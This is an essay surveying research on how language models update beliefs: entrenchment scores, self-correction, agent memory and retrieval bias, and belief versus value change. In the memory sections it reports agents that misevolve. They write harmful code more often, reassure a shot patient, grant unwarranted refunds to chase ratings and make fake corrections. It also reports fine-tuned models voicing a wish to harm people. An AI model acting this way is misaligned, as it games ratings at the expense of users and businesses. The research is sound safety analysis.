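He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a pattern that the martingale property does rule out, in which a model's present belief predicts how its belief will change. They fitted a straight line to many reasoning steps:

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error

Here b is the belief before a step, Δb is the change during the step, and the slope M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian, M is zero. If M is positive, high beliefs tend to rise compared with low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. Suppose M is 0.1 and beliefs of 50% do not change on average. A belief of 70% then rises by an average of two percentage points in one step and reaches about 82% after five.

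They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in three domains:

- questions about future events from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket
- disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView
- decisions to accept or reject papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference

The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given no special instruction, told to think critically, or told to argue only for their existing view. Each cell of the table averages 18 published scores, one for each of the six models under each of the three instruction conditions.

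| Domain | Step by step, average score | Significantly positive | Debate, average score | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.102 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 0.057 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

(For step-by-step paper review, He and colleagues report an average of 0.086. That matches their individual scores only if one ignores the minus signs.)

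Step-by-step reasoning gave positive scores in almost every case, with higher scores for opinions than for forecasts. Telling the models to think critically made little difference. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained specifically to reason at length, was less prone to entrenchment than the others.

Only three of the 54 step-by-step scores were negative, and all three came from paper review under the instruction to argue only for the existing view. That instruction ought to produce the most entrenchment, so the negative scores are strange, and something other than entrenchment may be affecting the measure.

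### What else could make the score positive

One possible explanation is that the reasoning is correct and the model's first guesses are too cautious. Suppose it says 60% where careful reasoning supports 80%, and 40% where careful reasoning supports 20%. Its beliefs then change by +20 and −20 points, and the slope is 0.4/0.2, or 2, which is far higher than any score in the study. It is therefore impossible to tell from the score alone whether reasoning exaggerated a belief or finished working it out.

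Accuracy can help distinguish them. He et al. compared the size of the Martingale Score with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting, combinations of model and instruction with larger Martingale Scores had worse Brier scores. A Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one worse than 0.25. If the positive Martingale Scores came mainly from useful computation, larger ones should have corresponded to better Brier scores.

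But this correlation does not show that reasoning made the forecasts worse than the models' first guesses. In fact, He and colleagues found a small tendency for beliefs to move towards the right answer during reasoning. They acknowledge that they did not establish the link with accuracy for paper review, and opinions on r/ChangeMyView have no correct answers to compare with.

A harder problem is how they measured belief. A separate judge, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. They instructed it to answer as "an independent third-party observer", so the numbers measure how far the reasoning convinced GPT-4o. The first number was GPT-4o's own opinion before it read any reasoning. If GPT-4o is more easily convinced by arguments for what it already thinks, the score will be positive even when the reasoning is balanced.

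The judge also received all the steps at once, so the ending could influence its first rating. Suppose a model's beliefs start at 50% and end unpredictably at 10% or 90%, which is consistent with the martingale property. If the judge rates the start at 45% when the ending is 10%, and at 55% when the ending is 90%, its first rating will predict the direction of every change. He et al. found that ratings from three other models and two people correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88. This is good evidence that the judges agreed on how confident a passage sounded, but they all did the same task and could share both biases.

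Random errors in the ratings have the opposite effect, as Akke, Yang and colleagues point out in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026). If a judge happens to rate the starting belief too high, the change that follows will look too low. For a perfect Bayesian measured with independent errors, the slope is

M = −(variance of the errors) / (variance of the beliefs + variance of the errors)

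If the beliefs had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the errors had one of 10, M would be −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. Random error therefore cannot explain the positive scores and may have hidden some entrenchment.

After correcting for this bias, Akke and colleagues found that models overreacted to new results, the reverse of entrenchment. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose batches of experiments in chemistry and biology and received the results after each batch. Their scores were negative at every stage, which indicates overreaction, and their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. Here too, a judge model inferred the beliefs from the models' reasoning, but the inferred beliefs agreed fairly well with the experiments the models chose (a correlation of 0.76).

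The two studies are compatible, because models in the earlier one mostly had only their own reasoning to respond to, while models in the later one received data in every round. A model that gives too much weight to its context would show both patterns. But new information does not always cause overreaction. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on rules with exceptions, updating the facts during the test, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type.

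### Whether the writing keeps up with the belief

Reading beliefs from a scratchpad makes sense only if the model's beliefs change along with the text. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows. Poor results on ordinary questions might only mean that the model can't solve them, so the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They then tested whether the model's later beliefs fit the option it chose.

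Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency of belief, but the same models made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and consistent-looking text do not necessarily occur together.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments that inserted errors into the written reasoning of several models as they solved school mathematics problems. Models in the DeepSeek R1 family still gave the correct final answer in 55 to 78% of cases while leaving the error in place, and they openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. The researchers checked whether the models had simply ignored their written reasoning and solved the problem again at the end, and concluded that they had not. The R1 models' written reasoning would therefore have wrongly suggested that they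 still accepted the mistake. Qwen3 4B, by contrast, openly recovered from 42.7% of the errors.

### Correcting mistakes without feedback

Models can also review an answer after giving it. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that this review often failed to improve models' answers to reasoning problems unless someone told the models whether the first answer was right. Later researchers argued that some of the gains in earlier studies had depended on such feedback.

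Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. They asked five models to answer questions, then review and revise their answers without outside information. One task was satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check. Another task used multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The table, calculated from the published results, gives the share of wrong answers that the models corrected and the share of correct answers that they made wrong.

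| Model | SAT, wrong answers corrected | SAT, correct answers lost | HLE, wrong answers corrected | HLE, correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro is Gemini 3 Pro Preview for SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE.)

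On SAT, the models changed wrong answers and nearly always kept correct ones. On HLE, four of the five lost more than half of their correct answers. Total accuracy on HLE still rose slightly because the models started with so many wrong answers, and the rise was statistically significant for DeepSeek and Flash Lite. But the four models that lost most of their correct answers were evidently not recognising which ones were correct, and their second answers were more like new guesses than corrections.

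A more direct sign that models treat their own words differently comes from a 2025 study by Tsui, which *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) summarises. Models could correct an error that the prompt attributed to someone else but often failed to correct the same error in their own output. The average rate of such failures across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the single word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The word contains no evidence about the answer, so the models must already have been able to find many of the errors. (These figures cover only mistakes, so they cannot show how many correct answers a "Wait" would lead a model to abandon.)

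*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, and found that they rarely detected their own mistakes during reasoning. Even when shown where the mistake was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. Inserting expressions of low confidence into the reasoning did steer them away from wrong lines of thought.

### When reasoning repairs a mistaken prior

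The SAT results suggest that reasoning can correct a belief when it includes a test the belief could fail. A formula is true or false under a proposed solution regardless of the model's initial assessment of that solution. Similarly, when models wrote out their counts of coin tosses, they then weighted old evidence correctly.

Such checks can also overcome what a model learned in training. *BIS Reasoning 1.0*, a Japanese benchmark, tests whether models can tell if a conclusion follows logically when it contradicts common belief. GPT-4o was right about 80% of the time, and the reasoning models Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini were right about 99% and 99.7% of the time. These models differ in other ways too, but results also depended on how much a model reasoned before answering. However, a model can judge that a conclusion follows without coming to believe it.

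Entrenchment is more likely when an early sentence is a guess and nothing later can contradict it. Longer reasoning may then make the problem worse. *FoE* (2026) found that when models wrote several solutions before answering, the first tended to be the best. In later solutions, the models reviewed their work less often and less thoroughly. When the researchers inserted a warning about an early error into the reasoning of Qwen3 8B, the later solutions often contained what *FoE* calls fake corrections, in which the model changed the wording but continued with the original faulty logic.

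Further rounds of review don't necessarily help either. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction settles on a stable answer as the model's uncertainty falls, in both moral and other tasks. But a model's uncertainty can fall for no good reason, as it did in the example of the model that wrote "yes" twice.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared methods that use only the model's own review with methods that consult external sources. It found that both improved accuracy, but the external methods did so more consistently. When a model runs a program or looks up a fact, it adds an observation to its scratchpad, as opening the box does in the example of the prize and the frog.

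## Experiments and deployed systems with external memory

When a conversation ends, a model loses whatever it looked up or worked out, unless an external memory later returns it to the context. ChatGPT and Claude have memory features that carry information about a user between conversations. Agents, which are models run in a loop to use tools and carry out long tasks, often keep notes on what worked and what failed.

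*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares external memory to a notebook. How long a revision lasts depends on what the software saves there and what it later retrieves.

### One cycle of a memory system

The cycle starts with choosing what to write to memory. If a user mentions in March that they have stopped eating meat, the software could save the whole conversation, or the model could write a short note, such as "User became vegetarian in March". The note is easier to find and takes less compute to reread, but it leaves out the user's reasons and how firm the decision sounded.

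The software then stores the text in a form it can search. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe the usual method in *ChatGPT, extended*. They built a chatbot that answers questions in the manner of Clark, a philosopher. Its memory held his publications instead of past conversations, but retrieval works the same way for both. They divided 58 publications, about 980,000 words, into 7,931 paragraphs. A separate network turned each paragraph into a vector of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together.

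When the user asks a question, the same network turns it into a vector, and the software looks for the nearest stored vectors. Suppose each vector had only two entries. The note about the user's diet is at (1, 0), a note about their car is at (0, 1), and a request for a dinner recipe is at (0.9, 0.2). The squared distance from the request is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05 for the diet note and 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45 for the car note, so the search returns the diet note.

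Finally, the software copies the results into the context. The chatbot used a version of GPT-3.5, and the software placed the 20 nearest paragraphs above the user's question, with an instruction to use them in the answer.

A memory store that only grows becomes expensive to keep and hard to search, so many systems merge, summarise or delete notes. A summary may count as stronger or weaker evidence than the record it replaces, as in the coin-toss experiments by Li and colleagues.

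An agent that repeatedly rewrites its notes can also lose most of their content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after every task. By the 60th step, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

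### Retrieved notes as a biased sample

According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a large memory store is little help to a model if retrieval is weak, because the relevant history never reaches the context. Retrieval can also mislead the model by returning true notes that together point to the wrong conclusion.

Suppose an agent has seven notes about a supplier's on-time deliveries and three about late ones. It starts out thinking that the supplier is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. If each note is independent evidence that changes the odds by a factor of 2, all ten notes together give odds of 2⁷/2³, or 16 to 1, that the supplier is reliable.

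| What the model counts | Odds that the supplier is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten notes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Only the three notes about late deliveries | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| All ten notes, counted twice | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The middle row shows the result when someone asks about problems with late deliveries and the software returns the three nearest notes. These are the three notes about late deliveries, because they most resemble the question. Three notes chosen at random would all be about late deliveries only once in 120 times, and would favour the correct conclusion 82% of the time. Searching by similarity is a good way to find notes on a subject, but it does not make the selection representative of all the notes.

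A reader who knew how the search worked could correct for this. The three notes are poor evidence against the supplier if the search would have found a few complaints about any supplier with a long history. But the model can't correct for it unless the context shows how many other notes there are. Software could add, for example, that it returned three notes out of ten.

Double counting can happen when an agent saves its conclusions alongside the evidence for them. After reading all ten notes, it might write another note concluding that the supplier is reliable, with odds of 16 to 1. If a later search returns both the conclusion and the ten notes, and the model treats the conclusion as independent evidence, the odds become 16 × 16, or 256 to 1, even though no new delivery has arrived. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model takes its own output as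 evidence. Memory makes it harder to avoid because the context in the next session may not show that the model wrote the conclusion.

Duplicate notes cause a different problem, because they can crowd other notes out of search results. In *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026), agents built on four GPT-5-class models had a six-turn conversation about a trip, with a context window too small to hold all of it. At the end, the agents recalled none of five facts without external memory and an average of 3.6 to 4.8 with it, depending on the model. The missing facts were all in the store, but the agents had saved up to 17 notes and searched only once, for eight notes. Several of those eight could be near-copies of each other. When the software compared each new note with the most similar existing one and rejected duplicates, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.

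### From Reflexion to Agentic Context Engineering

Three designs from 2023 established most of the ideas in current systems. In Reflexion, an agent that failed at a task wrote down what had gone wrong and read the note before trying again. Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues, gave simulated characters a text file called a memory stream. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes this file as containing their observations, beliefs, desires and plans. MemGPT let the model issue commands to move text between its context window and outside storage.

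*Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticizes methods like Reflexion for building a context for one interaction and then losing it, so the agent never accumulates knowledge. Zhang and colleagues propose Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) to accumulate this knowledge. The model attempts a task, reviews the attempt and its outcome, and draws out lessons. It then turns the lessons into short separate items, which ordinary software adds to a list. Each item has counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful, and the software periodically removes near-duplicates. Since the model never rewrites the whole list, one bad summary cannot wipe it out.

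"Agentic Context Engineering" tests its method, ACE, on AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated email, file and other apps. With DeepSeek V3.1 in every role and its weights unchanged, the average score rose from 42.4% to 59.4% after the agent had built up written notes on training tasks with known answers. Without those answers, the score still reached 57.2%, because the agent could learn from whether its code ran. Filling the context with worked examples instead of notes raised the score to only 46.0%.

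ACE scored 59.5% when it updated its notes during the test itself, against 51.9% for an earlier system called Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE had some advantage in that comparison because it began the test with notes from the training tasks, but it still scored 56.1% when it started with an empty list. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor that also lets an agent improve the procedure for writing and organising the context. The paper reports higher training accuracy than ACE from 4.8 times fewer attempts.

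Results on financial tasks show how much accuracy depends on the quality of the feedback. In FiNER, the model labels each item in company reports with one of 139 categories, and in Formula it applies financial formulas. The table gives the model's accuracy with and without access to the correct answers while it was writing its notes.

| Method | Correct answers available | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
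| No notes | – | 70.7% | 67.5% |
| ACE, notes from training tasks | Yes | 78.3% | 85.5% |
| ACE, notes from training tasks | No | 71.1% | 83.0% |
| ACE, updated during the test | Yes | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| ACE, updated during the test | No | 67.3% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated during the test | Yes | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated during the test | No | 68.3% | 62.5% |

On FiNER, both systems did worse than the model with no notes when they updated their notes during the test without seeing the correct answers. The model presumably recorded its own wrong labels as lessons and then followed them. The pattern is less clear on Formula, where ACE improved considerably even without the answers. Perhaps a model can often tell that a calculation has gone wrong but has more trouble spotting a wrong label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that without reliable feedback, misleading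 lessons can pollute the context.

### Stored experience that makes conduct worse

Feedback can also accurately measure the wrong thing. *MemEvoBench* (2026) describes a medical assistant whose user reports that caffeine relieves headaches. Because the user is pleased, the assistant saves this as successful advice. Users may judge an answer by how they feel soon afterwards, and a memory built from their reactions will favour whatever brings quick relief. When its memory is frozen, the assistant relies on what it learned in training and gives safe recommendations.

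Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured such effects in agents that learn from their own history. One agent, built on Qwen3-Coder 480B, solved programming tasks over three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. With these strategies in its context, the share of requests to write harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests when it had the strategies.

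None of the programming tasks had involved a harmful request. A record full of completed tasks may make the model more likely to complete the next one, as a list of examples does. However, Shao and colleagues compared a context with strategies to one with none, so some of the drop could come from having a long block of programming advice in the context, whatever its lessons were. A control with unrelated text of the same length would separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of the added text.

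They also wrote histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and recorded what the agents did next. In one history, previous patients had responded well to reassurance. When a new patient reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of trials across 40 such cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet chose the action with the best past results over the one that served the user or the business. None of them did so without the stored history. The researchers designed the histories to encourage shortcuts, so the rates indicate how easily such histories can mislead a model, not how often real agents acquire them.

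A simulated customer-service agent did acquire one. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had concluded that refunds bring high ratings. If it had started with a uniform prior, one high rating after one refund would have raised the predicted chance of another from 50% to 67%, which is thin support for a new policy. (This is a single run with ten test requests, so the exact size of the jump means little.)

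The agent may well have been right that refunds please customers, but it mistakenly treated ratings as the goal. Whether that counts as a changed belief or a changed value is a separate question, as is what happens when notes pass on attitudes.

Instructing the agents to treat their memories as reference material and decide for themselves partly helped. The programming agent's refusal rate recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the rate of bad choices in the designed histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

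### Keeping up with a user who changes their mind

Another problem is that a true note about a user can become false. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested whether models could follow such changes. It used 2,400 histories of invented users, each with 10 to 50 sessions, covering health, politics, personal values and products. People wrote 40% of the histories and a model generated the rest. Annotators rated the user's views after every session on scales from −1 to 1. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, estimated those views from either the current session alone or the current session plus the five most relevant earlier ones.

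For sessions in which new evidence changed the user's mind, the score is

1 − (error in the model's estimate) / (size of the user's change)

Suppose a user's support for a treatment falls from 0.6 to 0.2 after they read a new trial. A model that estimates the new level at 0.3 is off by 0.1, a quarter of the change, so it scores 0.75. A model that still estimates 0.6 scores zero. Adding earlier sessions raised the score for all seven models, by 0.09 on average. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.83.

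Myakala and colleagues also claim that retrieval does almost nothing to stop models from nudging users towards new opinions, and that models which track real changes well are worse at resisting this kind of drift. Their experiment can't support either claim, because the models were estimating views from finished conversations and so couldn't nudge anyone. The published formula for drift is also faulty. It measures how similar the direction of change in the model's estimate is to the direction of change in the user's real view, then subtracts that similarity from 1. In the sessions it applies to, the user's view is supposed to stay the same, so the similarity is zero and every model gets a perfect score of 1. If the view did move slightly, a model that followed it exactly would get the worst score. The reported scores range from 0.57 to 0.81, so either the users' views did change or the researchers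 calculated something else.

Another of their measures shows more directly whether models respond to evidence. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which a model's estimate moved noticeably, minus the same share for sessions without new evidence. Retrieval raised this difference for every model, from an average of 0.31 to 0.39. Access to earlier sessions therefore seems to have helped these models distinguish a real change of mind from ordinary conversation, though all seven are old by 2026 standards.

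### Whether a stored note is one of the system's beliefs

Everything so far leaves open whether a note in storage is itself a belief or only a text that can cause one. The standard argument for the first view predates language models. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. They name four features of the case:

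- When the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- He can get the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are unsure whether a belief requires the last of these, but they think the others are crucial.

Many agents fail because they seldom search their memory. Those tested by Khan and Lipizzi could search their notes in about a ten-thousandth of a second, but did so only once per run. Slow memory can also cause failures. When Khan and Lipizzi fixed the time available for memory in each turn and slowed the store until no search could finish in that time, the agents needlessly repeated 7.2 of 12 actions on average, compared with none when the store was fast. Software can ensure that memory is consulted by searching it before every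 action, whether or not the model initiates a search.

Language models do not automatically accept a document in their context; they sometimes follow it and sometimes keep to what they learned in training. Shao and colleagues made agents safer by telling them to treat memories only as reference material, but this also made acceptance less automatic, so the agents' notes were less like beliefs by Clark and Chalmers's test.

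Smart and colleagues compare their own chatbot with Otto and conclude that it falls short, because Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas separate software searched the chatbot's store and handed the results to the model. GPT-3.5 had already learned a fair amount about Clark's philosophy in training, but they argue that this does not matter provided the model actually uses the retrieved passages, since a person who can do long multiplication mentally may still do it on paper. The objection about who starts the search has less force against MemGPT, where the model issues the commands.

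Gertler rejects the argument itself in *The Narrow Mind*. Gertler argues that the notebook affects Otto's behaviour only by giving him a conscious belief when he reads it. If that belief stays the same, changing the notebook makes no difference to what he does. This holds exactly for a language model, because p(y | c) depends on stored text only through the context c. Clark and Chalmers could answer that Inga's memory also has to come to mind before it guides her. Gertler accepts this and concludes that unrecalled memories are not, strictly speaking, part of the mind either.

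Gertler also imagines that Otto shares his notebook with a twin who trusts it equally. On Clark and Chalmers's view, the two would share the same beliefs, which Gertler finds deeply troubling. Such sharing is ordinary for language models. Many agents can read one store, and the instances of a model already share everything in its weights, so the objection has less force for them than for people. Clark and Chalmers themselves imagine a physical duplicate of Otto who has 51st Street written in his notebook. This case closely parallels that of two assistants with identical weights and different stored notes, which will give different answers.

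Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa make a different objection, that close and reliable contact with a resource doesn't make it part of a thought process. Khan and Lipizzi concede this and claim only that a fast store can fill the same role as a context window. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan looks instead at what the whole system can do. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argued that nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them in light of evidence from the world, and that a bare model only predicts sequences. He allowed that a larger system that regularly consulted outside sources was a harder case. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he adds that caution about the word "belief" gradually becomes less necessary as developers give such systems more capabilities.

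The supplier example suggests a more practical test than any of these. With the same ten notes, the agent can rate the supplier 94% or 11% likely to be reliable, depending on the question's wording. An agent like that has no settled belief about the supplier, even if every note is accurate and easy to reach. To find out what a system with memory believes, an experimenter would have to ask in many different wordings, with the memory switched on.

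### Memory as a substitute for further training

If text can carry knowledge from one session to the next, developers might not need to keep updating a model's weights after release. Zhang and colleagues make many of the arguments for relying on text instead. Editing notes generally costs less than changing weights, and different models can use the same notes. People can read the notes and delete any that are false, outdated or private. Zhang and colleagues also cite GEPA, which revises a prompt after reviewing records of past attempts. It achieved up to 10 to 20% higher accuracy than a form of reinforcement learning, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts.

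Long contexts also have drawbacks. Khan and Lipizzi point out that a model has to process every token in its window at each step, that models often miss facts in the middle of a long text, and that a long-running agent will eventually fill any window. Zhang and colleagues partly address the first problem with software that saves and reuses the computation for text that does not change. In one test with GPT-5.1, this covered 91.8% of the input and cut the input's price by 82.6%. Reusing computation does not help with overlooked facts or full windows. A searchable store helps with both, but it exposes the model to the biases of retrieval.

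One argument for further training is that a note is just more context, so the zero-prior limit of the mixture theory applies to it too. Another is that weight updates can improve predictions beyond what reading achieves, as they did for models with standard attention in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* However, those updates did not help with recalling facts, which notes are good for.

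Memory also relies on abilities that only training has provided so far. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the notes will contain no useful lessons if no model can draw them from its attempts. In Xu and colleagues' puzzles, reinforcement learning improved how well models handled corrections far more than written instructions did. A developer can use notes to tell a model that a user has moved, but teaching it how much to trust its notes may still require changing the weights.

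Continual training avoids bad notes, but it can also make a model less safe. Shao and colleagues also studied models that trained themselves on programming problems they had written themselves. The models' safety declined gradually over 200 training steps, without the sudden change that the refund caused. When the researchers gave one such model extra safety training, its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. By contrast, an operator who finds the note about refunds can delete it, and the agent returns to the behavior its weights produce without the note.

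## How to tell a change of values from a change of beliefs

Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer-service agent that began to favour refunds after one earned a high rating. The agent may have come to believe that the company cared most about ratings, or it may have come to prefer highly rated outcomes to ones that served the company. A memo on company policy should correct the mistaken belief but would leave the new preference unchanged.

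An agent's actions depend on its beliefs about the facts and on its values, which determine how it ranks outcomes when those beliefs stay the same. Suppose an agent acts whenever the probability of success times the benefit exceeds a threshold of 4.

| | Probability | Benefit | Product | Acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | No |
| After a change of belief | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
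| After a change of value | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Yes |

An observer who sees only that the agent has started to act can't tell whether its beliefs or its values changed. One way to find out is to tell the agent that the probability is 0.2. Suppose it accepts this figure. If only its belief had changed, the probability times the benefit falls back to 2 and the agent stops. If its values had changed so that the benefit is now 30, the product is still 6 and the agent carries on.

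The facts to hold constant include facts about other people. An assistant that aims to give users what they want will rank a lentil recipe above a beef one once it reads that the user is vegetarian. It still prefers that users be satisfied, so only its belief about the user has changed. An experimenter who asked it to compare the recipes without specifying the user's diet would mistake this for a change of values.

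### Why conduct alone cannot settle it

Telling the agent the probability works only if the agent multiplies probabilities by benefits. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper divides an agent into a reward function, which scores what the agent might do in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behavior and contains all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, and any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because the planner could ignore the scores.

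Watching for longer does not help, since the proof lets the observer know everything the agent would ever do. Preferring simple explanations does not help either. Someone who always opens an umbrella in the rain may like being dry and choose well, or like being wet and choose as badly as possible. The perverse explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it only reverses both parts. It is simpler still to say that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. (The results on simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable language in which to measure it, and the argument that sensible explanations are more complex is mostly informal.)

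Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that in physics, two theories that make identical predictions are equally useful. But anyone who wants to help the person with the umbrella has to know whether that person wants shelter.

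The problem would remain even if the agent were perfectly rational. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Suppose he thinks it has a 50% chance of success, and money would be worth half as much to him if she died. A prize of 100 for success is then worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same prize for failure is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25, so he bets as if the chance of success were two in three.

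An agent's choices stay the same if we multiply its probability for some state of the world by any positive number, divide the worth of every outcome in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

Varying the stakes reveals some of these cases. Suppose that his wife's death would make Mr. Smith cautious, so that a sum x would be worth only √x to him. With a prize of 100, he would rather bet on a particular kind of success that has a 10% chance (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on failure, which has a 50% chance (0.5 × √100 = 5). With a prize of 9, he would rather bet on failure (0.5 × √9 = 1.5) than on that success (0.1 × 9 = 0.9). An observer would notice that his bets no longer imply a consistent set of beliefs. But if her death would instead halve the value of any sum to him, his bets would look consistent at every stake.

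Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proposes a way around this, which is to have people bet on something they have no stake in. His example is a woman who gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovery and would value money more if he recovered. She hears that a doctor has predicted recovery, but also that there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are noise. The experimenter has her bet on whether the doctor is a charlatan, once supposing that her husband recovers and once supposing that he does not. Money has a single value to her within each case, so the bets reveal her probabilities. Call them A if he recovers and B if he does not. By Bayes' rule, her original belief in recovery must be

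A × (1 − 2B) / (A − B)

If A is 20% and B is 60%, the formula gives 10%. The method assumes that she does not care about the doctor's honesty for its own sake and that she updates by Bayes' rule, although Tsakas describes how extra data could correct for other ways of updating. An experimenter could ask a language model the same questions about a claim in its context, but the answers would have to be precise. If B were 55% instead of 60%, the formula would give 5.7%, and errors of five percentage points are common in models' stated probabilities.

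### Four accounts of what context changes

On one account, moral views are themselves beliefs, so evidence and argument can change them. Researchers already write of models' "moral beliefs", as Geng and colleagues do in reviewing earlier work. Suppose that sparing some animals pain is worth 50 if animal suffering matters morally, and nothing if it does not. A model that gives this moral claim a probability of 0.2 expects a benefit of 10. If an argument raises the probability to 0.6, the expected benefit rises to 30. In the table above, the same rise counted as a change of value, but here a change of moral belief produced it. An argument can have this effect without any new observation by showing what follows from views the model already holds, much as trial division shows that 391 is not prime.

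David Hume argued that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do, and Armstrong and Mindermann treat their result as an instance of his point. Defenders of the account can accept this, provided the model already gives some probability to a moral premise that the argument can use. A model that accepts the argument's conclusion but chooses as before is a bigger problem for them, because its moral beliefs would not determine how it ranks outcomes.

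On another account, context changes which character the model is simulating, but not its trained tendencies. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network trained on human text learns to simulate many characters, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. A long political essay could then change the ranking behind the next answer by providing evidence about which character is speaking, without changing any character's own ranking.

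Some of Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on essentially the same code did not have this broad effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request does not suggest a malicious author. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. The possibilities range from a network that has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant to one that has no goals and runs characters as an operating system runs programs.

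A more radical account is that a model has no values apart from its context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes preferences as "a context-indexed family of stances", in which the model's stance in a neutral context is distinct and not an average of its other stances. Even a new chat gives the model some context, because it contains a question and formatting that marks whose turn it is. On this view, the values a model expresses in a new chat are no more its real values than those it expresses after a debate.

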